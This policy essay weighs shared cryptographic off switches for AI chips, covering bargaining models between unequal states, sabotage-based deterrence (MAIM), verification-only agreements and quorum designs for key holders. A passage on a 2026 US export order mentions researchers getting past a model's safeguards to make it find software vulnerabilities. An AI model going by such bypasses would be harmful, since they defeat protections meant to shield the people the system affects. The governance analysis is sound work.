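A leading state needs to prove that it will show restraint later, when it no longer has to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game in which State A is ahead and wants to convince State B that it won't use a decisive advantage against B's sovereignty, so that B has no reason to attack first. How much A would gain by exploiting its advantage depends partly on the signal it sent earlier. Giving B a key could be such a signal, because A would then risk losing the use of its chips if it turned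 against B. But the signal would convince B only while A still depended on chips that B could stop.

### Sabotage as a veto without a key

Some states may already have a veto. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that major powers can stop each other's AI projects by attacking them, and that this threat deters any of them from trying to dominate. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power and, as a last resort, to missile strikes or a wider conflict.

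Any one rival that sees an unacceptable risk can act, so the arrangement is like a licence that every key holder must sign. Aarne and Petrie describe the mutual veto as a less explosive variant of MAIM. A veto is also easier to reverse, since a key holder that refuses to sign can change its mind the next day, while a bombed data centre takes years to rebuild.

A key adds less for a weaker state that can already threaten sabotage. Suppose that threat lowers the strong state's fallback from 85 to 70, while the weaker state's stays at 5. The split without a key is then 82.5 and 17.5. A mutual veto that brings it to 75 and 25 adds 7.5 units for the weaker state, half of what it added before. A key mostly gives a state with skilled hackers and missiles a safer threat in place of a dangerous one, but it may be the only veto available to a state with neither. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*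 (2025) treats deterrence by sabotage as stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and disrupt them, and most states can do neither.

Unlike a key, sabotage needs nobody's consent and can reach chips that have no switch. Hendrycks and colleagues add that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A key would then be worth more to the weaker state, but a leading state that had just made itself safe from sabotage would have less reason to hand out keys.

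### When unequal states would keep the agreement

Even if both states accept a deal, one may still be tempted to break it. Aarne and Petrie's model of two rivals, used earlier to explain why a state that had escaped the rules might turn on the others, also applies here. In it, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and breaking it first is worth V × (1 − c) × p, where V is the value of winning, c is the chance of catastrophe and p is the breaker's chance of winning. The agreement holds as long as breaking it is worth less than 1.

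With V at 1.5 and c at 10%, the limit is the 74% given earlier. Aarne and Petrie's main text has 75%, but 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 is 1.0125, so breaking the agreement is already slightly better than keeping it at that point. A more important slip is their claim that the agreement holds whatever the chance of winning if c is above 1 ÷ V. Even a state certain to win gets only V × (1 − c) from breaking the agreement, which is below 1 when c is above 1 − 1 ÷ V. The correct threshold is 33% for a V of 1.5, where their formula gives 67%, and 67% for a V of 3, where theirs gives 33%. Their formula therefore makes agreements look too safe when states value victory highly.

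| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Value of defeat | Breaking pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0 | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 0 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.3 | 68% |

The last row quantifies the earlier point that a state is more willing to gamble if it thinks it could tolerate defeat.

The assumption that the two sides are equal matters more than any of these changes, because the agreement holds only if neither side gains by breaking it. Suppose the leader would have an 80% chance of winning if it broke the agreement first, and the laggard 60%. The average, 70%, is below the limit. But the leader's expected value from breaking the agreement is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81 for the laggard, so the leader breaks it.

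The same calculation applies to joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might join. But at the 10% risk of catastrophe they use, it would stay out, because racing is worth 1.08 to it and joining is worth 1. It would join only if it thought the risk was above 1 − 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.8), or about 17%.

Otherwise, as they note, the laggard could offer concessions, whose size can be estimated with the bargaining rule. If both race from the start, the leader can expect 1.08 and the laggard 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The agreement is worth 2 in total, compared with 1.35 from racing, so the surplus is 0.65. If the states can transfer benefits freely and split the surplus equally, the leader ends up with about 1.4 and the laggard with 0.6. When the sides are this unequal, the model itself predicts a split of about 70 to 30 in favour of the stronger state.

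A stable agreement can be only so lopsided. Aarne and Petrie observe that if states valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, V would lie between 2 and 10, depending on how much a state gets under the agreement. A state that gets 10 of the 100 units in the first illustration could gain tenfold by winning everything. Even with a 20% chance of winning, it would race, because racing is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to it, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. If it gets 25 units, V falls to 4 and racing is worth only 0.72, so it stays in. The strong state, with 75 units and an 80% chance, values racing at 0.96 and also stays in, though by a small margin. The leader may therefore have a selfish reason to give a weaker rival a veto, if the rival has a real chance of winning a race.

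*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the gap between the two states in its model from the start. Each state chooses whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe can be much worse than defeat, and if both states fear it enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race because each is so afraid of being overtaken. When the gap is wider, in some cases the leader prefers to pause and the laggard races to catch up.

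Balance-of-power guarantees keep states closely matched, so if one collapsed, it would leave them in the position where Roussel and colleagues find racing most likely. The states they study have no off switch, however, and a sprint by either side would be harder for as long as a switch worked.

### States that make no chips

Most countries are not competing to build frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked general-purpose models. Other countries mostly rent access over the internet, and they learned in June 2026 how quickly a government can withdraw it.

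On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the department had sent it. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

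The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after 19 days.

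The order did not require anyone to stop a chip, so a key to the off switch would have given foreign governments no say in it. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The order required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm also notes that the department's earlier advice did not treat remote use of software as an export.

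One short episode is weak evidence of how governments will behave. It hurt American customers and an American company, which is a reason not to repeat it in the same form. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a "fragile truce". Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. If companies learn to verify nationality, the next order could cut off only foreigners, with much less harm to Americans. Chatham House has already suggested that the United States and its partners should control access to running models as well as chips.

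Competition between suppliers gives dependent states some protection. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that countries worried about American restrictions may turn to Chinese AI. A second supplier gives these countries a better fallback when they bargain, but only while that supplier keeps selling. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its future models too.

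A safer fallback is a copy of a model on a country's own chips. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The copy would be somewhat less capable than the best closed models. In a July 2026 test of 41 hacking tasks, the leading open model, Kimi K3, never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20 such break-ins. Aarne and Petrie's sharing guarantee could offer better models. A leading state would send its model in protected form to chips in other countries. Those countries could run the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leading state could not take it back.

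Both fallbacks depend on chips that keep running, so an off switch can leave a weak state worse off than before. If a country runs a downloaded model on chips without a switch, no foreign government can suddenly cut it off without an attack. If the chips need an operating licence, the key holders could stop the model from running. The country's own key protects it only if the other holders can't outvote it, so a country offered one vote among many might reasonably prefer older chips without a switch, even if that means having no vote.

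### A key for a group of states

A hundred small states can't each have a veto, because any one of them could then block everything, and a strong state would need to pressure only one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a single approver, to give those states a stake in the agreement, but they leave the details open.

The cryptography is simple if the chip checks a separate signature from each key holder. Four large powers would have ordinary keys, and a bloc of, say, twenty states would hold the fifth. The bloc would split its key with FROST, so the chip would still receive one normal signature. If changing the rules requires all five signatures, and the bloc's signature requires eleven of its twenty members, any ten members can block a new rule.

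A strong state could still bribe the bloc's members to sign. Suppose a new rule is worth 15 units to the strong state and leaves each of the bloc's twenty members 1 unit worse off. The bloc would lose 20 units in total, so it should refuse. But the strong state needs only eleven signatures. It can pay eleven members slightly more than 1 unit each and still gain nearly 4. The other nine members each lose 1 unit and receive no payment. If the bloc required sixteen signatures, buying them would cost more than the rule was worth. But five members could then prevent the bloc from signing anything, including a safety rule that the other fifteen wanted.

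Members could also agree to share any payment equally, or to vote in public so the others would see who had changed sides. Neither helps against a threat to withdraw military protection, which a government may not want to admit it has received. A bloc whose members depend on different great powers would be harder for any one power to capture, though its members would also find it harder to agree.

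The bloc would gain most by using its key to bargain for assurances that the key itself doesn't provide. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states, alone or in coalitions, to negotiate published criteria for restricting models, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. They also recommend pooling money for regional computing centres. A single small country has little to offer in return for such assurances, but twenty countries whose signature the great powers need could demand them as a condition of joining the scheme. They would need to do so before the powers have chips that work without that signature.

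## Sharing the switch compared with the alternatives

A state deciding whether to accept a key has to consider the alternatives. One government might hold the switch alone, or supplier states might rely on export bans. States might also verify each other's use of AI chips without being able to stop it, or leave the chips uncontrolled. The table compares these four options with a shared switch, under which five states hold keys and any three together can sign operating licences and rule changes. The "host state" is the one where the chips are located.

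| Power | No chip controls | Export bans only | Verification only | Switch held by one government | Shared switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chips already in use | Owner and host state | Owner and host state | Owner and host state | Also the switch's holder, in any country | Also any three key holders, in any country |
| Preventing a justified stop | Owner and host state | Owner and host state | Owner and host state, though others may see the violation | The switch's holder | Any three key holders |
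| Changing the rules | Chip maker | Chip maker | Whoever signs the firmware | The switch's holder | Any three key holders |
| Deciding who gets future chips | Chip firms | Chip firms and their governments | Chip firms and their governments | Chip firms and their governments | Chip firms and their governments |

An export ban takes effect before a sale, so it doesn't stop chips that a buyer already has. Verification can give other states evidence of a dangerous training run, but they would still need sanctions, sabotage or force to end it. Either kind of switch adds a way to stop chips abroad by withholding licences. The host state can cut off the electricity under every option.

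Without a switch, a government can protect a laboratory on its soil by doing nothing. Verification makes this harder to hide, because a refusal to provide records is a warning sign. If one government holds the switch, no other government can keep an offender's chips running, but the holder can keep licensing its own laboratories. Under the shared switch, a key holder that wants to protect an offender needs two more signatures.

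The chip maker can already change how a chip behaves through signed firmware, and an export ban doesn't affect that power. Verification also needs firmware, which somebody has to sign. A formal switch gives the power to one government or to any three of the five.

Under every option in the table, the supply side still chooses who can buy chips in the future. With no controls, chip firms would choose their own customers until a government stepped in. If one country alone held the switch, it would most likely be the United States, which already has the most leverage over supply. It could then coerce buyers suddenly by turning off their chips and slowly by cutting off new supply.

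Whether sharing the switch spreads or concentrates power therefore depends on the alternative. Sharing divides three of the four powers that one government would hold if it controlled the switch alone, but compared with verification, it lets any three key holders stop foreign chips, which nobody could do before. A state that expects the United States to build a switch anyway has good reason to ask for a key, while a state that thinks nobody will build one has more reason to oppose the idea altogether.

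### Verification without a switch

Under a verification-only agreement, chips would prove what they had computed, but no outsider could stop them. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which a group of states, ideally including every state that can make AI chips, adds security processors to a significant fraction of its data-centre chips. Each state would use them to show that it was following agreed norms, such as a limit on the size of models. If a state broke the norms or stopped providing proof, the others would retaliate in other ways, and would probably stop observing the limits too.

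The proofs could reveal very little. A processor might sign a statement that a training run stayed below the limit without disclosing the model or the data. A military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only such statements. If few of these processors existed, states could use them only to test finished models. States could also start without a treaty by voluntarily proving claims about their own projects, so that rivals felt less pressure to cut corners.

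Aarne and Petrie argue that this adds little coercive power, because the owner knows what each proof reveals and can refuse to provide it without the chip shutting down. They concede that ready-made proofs would make reporting requirements somewhat easier to impose. A government could still punish an owner who refused, but only through the courts or the police.

This argument holds only if the hardware stays limited to verification. Different firmware could make the same FlexHEG processor enforce rules instead. If updates are compulsory, whoever signs them could turn a verification chip into one that needs an operating licence. Owners would be safer if they could decline updates, and safer still if the processor had no circuit for blocking data.

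Aarne and Petrie think a verification-only agreement would probably also be more stable than binding rules. If one side catches the other cheating, it can abandon the limits at once, because its own chips never enforced them. The cheater gets only a short head start, so its chance of winning the race stays near 50%. With the values in their model, breaking the agreement would be worth about 0.68, compared with 1 for keeping it. Under binding rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass them could get much further ahead while its rivals worked out how to bypass the rules on their own chips.

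The argument for binding rules is that they keep the agreement from collapsing suddenly. Under verification alone, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement failed, they could immediately use all of them for the kinds of training they had given up, a danger that Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". With binding rules, a state that had not found a way around them could leave the agreement only gradually, by building new chips.

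An agreement that is less likely to collapse could still be more dangerous if its collapse is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verification agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing, and a collapse has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 3%. If a binding agreement has a 15% chance of collapsing, but its slower collapse is half as likely to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is about 2.3%. Binding rules would also be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking them, before anyone could respond. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought such a rapid advantage implausible, though that judgement depends on how quickly AI systems can act.

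Verification is also weaker at dealing with missing chips, because a smuggler will not volunteer proofs, and neither will a government that has hidden chips it reported as lost. Binding rules stay in force wherever a chip goes. They could also reduce surveillance, because states would have less need to know who owns each chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that under a mature system of binding rules, most AI computing might go untracked and uninspected. Verification adds less coercive power than binding rules, but it may require states to collect more information about each other.

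Verification also leaves punishment to whoever already has the means. The United States can stop selling chips to a small country that violates the norms, but if the United States violates them, the small country can publish the evidence and has no chips to withhold. Verification therefore doesn't create a new means of coercion, but it makes the existing inequality in control over chip supply more important.

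Under Aarne and Petrie's compromise, chips would block a few especially dangerous kinds of training outright, and states would share verified safety tests of other powerful models. Key holders would have less discretion than under a licence covering all computing, but they would still decide what the chips block.

### Why a chip-leading state would give up sole control

A state that could hold the switch alone would lose leverage by sharing it. It could no longer threaten to shut down a foreign data centre by itself, and its partners might refuse to stop a training run that it considered dangerous. If the scheme also covered the state's own chips, its partners could shut those down too.

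The main argument for sharing the switch is that foreign buyers might otherwise reject the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off switch could deter widespread use of governed chips, even among allies. Rivals that reject the switch might also invest more in their own chips, which the leader could not switch off.

This benefit can be weighed against the harm done when partners refuse a justified request. Suppose buyers with 40% of foreign computing power would accept a switch held by one state, and buyers with 90% would accept a shared one. If dangerous training runs are spread evenly across foreign computing power, a state that holds the switch alone can stop 40% of them. If it shares the switch and its partners agree to 70% of its justified requests, it can stop 63% (0.9 × 0.7). Sharing stops more dangerous runs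 as long as the partners agree to more than 44% of these requests (40 ÷ 90).

If the state instead wants the switch for trade disputes, and its partners would support only 5% of those requests, sharing cuts its reach from 40% to 4.5%. A state that wants to prevent dangerous AI may therefore gain by sharing the switch, but one that wants general leverage would lose most of that leverage.

If buyers can't get good chips elsewhere, the case for sharing the switch is weaker, and the leading state can more easily keep it to itself. The share of buyers who would accept a foreign switch might then be 85% instead of 40%, and the partners would have to agree about 94% of the time to make sharing worthwhile.

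Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly from self-interest that governments will regulate AI anyway and that chip makers would rather meet one international standard than build different products for each country. Gomes compares this with civil aviation, where almost 200 countries follow common standards. However, those standards don't let a group of countries switch off another country's aircraft, so the comparison supports a common design for security hardware much better than it supports shared control of a switch.

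Gomes also points out that the United States already attaches conditions to chip sales. A programme that began in 2007 let approved buyers in China receive certain sensitive goods without a separate licence for each purchase if they accepted monitoring. In August 2025 the government let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Both examples suggest the United States might accept governed chips in exchange for wider sales. But it set the terms alone in both cases, so neither example gives much reason to expect it to share the keys.

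### Starting with one holder and adding others

Control doesn't have to be shared from the start. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, in *flexHEG*, a talk on the technology, proposed that one state or a small group could begin with the power to sign rules. Signed updates would later bring in more states without anyone having to make new chips. He calls this having "a quorum to change the quorum". It might proceed as follows:

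1. The chips accept any update signed by state A.
2. A signs an update that requires both A and B to sign all later ones.
3. A and B sign an update that adds C, D and E and requires any three of the five signatures.

After the second step, A can't take back sole control of the updated chips. This works only if an update can change the list of keys in the chip. Petrie's security blocks have a permanent public key, so A would instead have to split its existing private key. The others could not verify that A had destroyed its copy of the whole key.

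States can also use updates to shrink the quorum. After the third step, A, B and C could sign one that removed D and E. Requiring four signatures for changes to the quorum would prevent this. Changes to the quorum must also require at least as many signatures as any other decision. If new rules needed four signatures but changes to the quorum needed only three, three states could lower the requirement for new rules and then write whatever rules they liked.

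Davidad also wants updates to be able to rule out certain policies permanently, so that states can make credible commitments. They might commit, for example, to never removing a key holder. This would protect D and E, but the others could then never exclude a state whose key had been stolen.

Some of his other requirements would limit the first holder even while it was the only holder. The authority would have to publish its policies, apart from some confidential test data, and would have no secret way to shut down a data centre. No future update could make a chip secretly reveal its owner's data. Chips could also receive new rules through a link that lets data in but not out. These safeguards would reduce the risk of spying and secret shutdowns, but the first holder could still announce a harmful rule and enforce it.

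Davidad suggests updates might arrive as often as every ten minutes, to allow a quick response to an AI emergency. One government could sign that fast, but five would probably have to approve emergency measures in advance. The first holder of the switch could therefore argue, with some reason, that sharing control would make the switch less effective.

He explains how the first holder, A, could share control, but not why it would. Buyers have the most influence before they buy the chips. Once their data centres depend on chips that A can stop, A has less to gain by keeping a promise to share. Buyers could insist that the promise be built into the original firmware. For example, the firmware could accept A's signature alone for two years, then require three of five signatures.

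Such a promise would bind A only for the chips it had already sold. At the growth and retirement rates in the earlier illustration, those chips would make up 16% of the world's computing power by the time control widened, so the promise would have to cover later generations of chips too.

A rival with its own chips could offer a better incentive. For example, China might agree to put the shared switch in Huawei's chips if the United States shared control of the switch in Nvidia's. The United States would then gain some control over chips it otherwise couldn't stop. A leader that expected rivals to catch up might also share control early, while it could still negotiate favourable voting rules. Neither incentive is strong while the leader expects to stay far ahead.

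### American bills in December 2026

The American bills closest to becoming law would not create a shared switch. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three measures on chips. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to governing chips after their sale. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips abroad, by location or through inventory checks. An earlier draft allowed facility inspections, company statements, or location signals, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). These methods provide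 evidence of smuggling but do not shut a chip down.

The other two measures strengthen supply leverage. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align their controls. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing rules from an outright ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted tools in China.

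The package therefore amounts to export bans plus verification, with the results going to one government rather than other states. It would give the United States more information about foreign chips and more control over future supply, but no new way to switch off chips already in use.

The AI kill switch bill introduced in July 2026, which James described, would give the government legal power over companies that run the most powerful models, so no chip would need to check a signature. The bill could help stop a dangerous model run by an American company, but it would do little about a copy of that model on foreign chips. It would also give other governments no vote, even if their hospitals or businesses depended on the model.

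### Nvidia and China

In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would give hackers and hostile states something to exploit. His example was the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that let the government obtain the keys to private calls.

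The Clipper Chip also shows the limits of splitting a key. Two US agencies each held half of the key to every chip, but both belonged to the same government, and few private buyers wanted the product. Dividing a key among independent states would partly address the objection that one government controls both halves. It would also make the signing key harder to steal, but it would not protect against a flaw in the circuit that checks signatures, so Reber's security argument still applies to a shared switch.

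Nvidia has been more willing to track chips. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the Act's requirements. Nvidia's industry association had called them "potentially infeasible" in March, as Newsroom America reports. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says the Fleet Intelligence tool, whose wider use Martin reported, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but cautions against thinking of it as a remote shutdown system.

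Chinese officials have been less ready to separate tracking from shutdown. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip in July 2025, it cited both American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's remote shutdown technology was mature.

Bloomberg reported the following month that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. This is only weak evidence that buyers may reject chips with a foreign switch, because China also wanted to help its own chip makers, and the back-door accusation gave it a convenient reason to do so.

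### Supporters and critics of joint authorisation

Gomes supports joint authorisation partly because computing power is unevenly distributed. One study Gomes cites found that the United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with AI chips, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. Other countries therefore depend heavily on open models that they can download and adapt. Gomes fears that restricting those models without a supervised alternative would drive users to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools.

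Gomes would instead build safeguards into the chips and place them under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. No single government, company or regulator could revoke a licence or slow down a chip. Regional organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur would verify compliance, so countries that buy chips would have a role in supervising them. A 2025 proposal from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, was closer to control by one government. Gomes reports that the institute recommended including continuous licensing of chips used for certain frontier models in the US government's AI plan.

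Jai Vipra, one of the critics Gomes cites, warned in 2024 that effective hardware controls would let governments monitor and shut down computing they found inconvenient. Vipra also expected the controls to spread to new purposes, as surveillance technology often does. Requiring several governments to agree to a shutdown would protect a company that only one of them disliked, but it would do little for a group that most of them wanted to silence.

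Gomes would therefore add public records of every enforcement action, independent audits and formal seats for civil society organisations, and would have the rules lapse unless the authorities renewed them. A chip stops if officials fail to renew its operating licence, but it should be free to run if they fail to renew the rule that requires licences. This would have to be written into the firmware, because otherwise a chip could go on requiring licences that nobody had authority to issue.

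The proposal is also more restrictive than Gomes suggests. Its initial rules are meant to record what chips do without restricting what developers can build. But chips would have to prove their compliance to an oversight authority at regular intervals, and a missed check-in would reduce their capabilities. If the authority could reject a valid proof, it could slow down any chip it chose. The check-in would then act as an operating licence, so the same joint authorisation would have to cover it.
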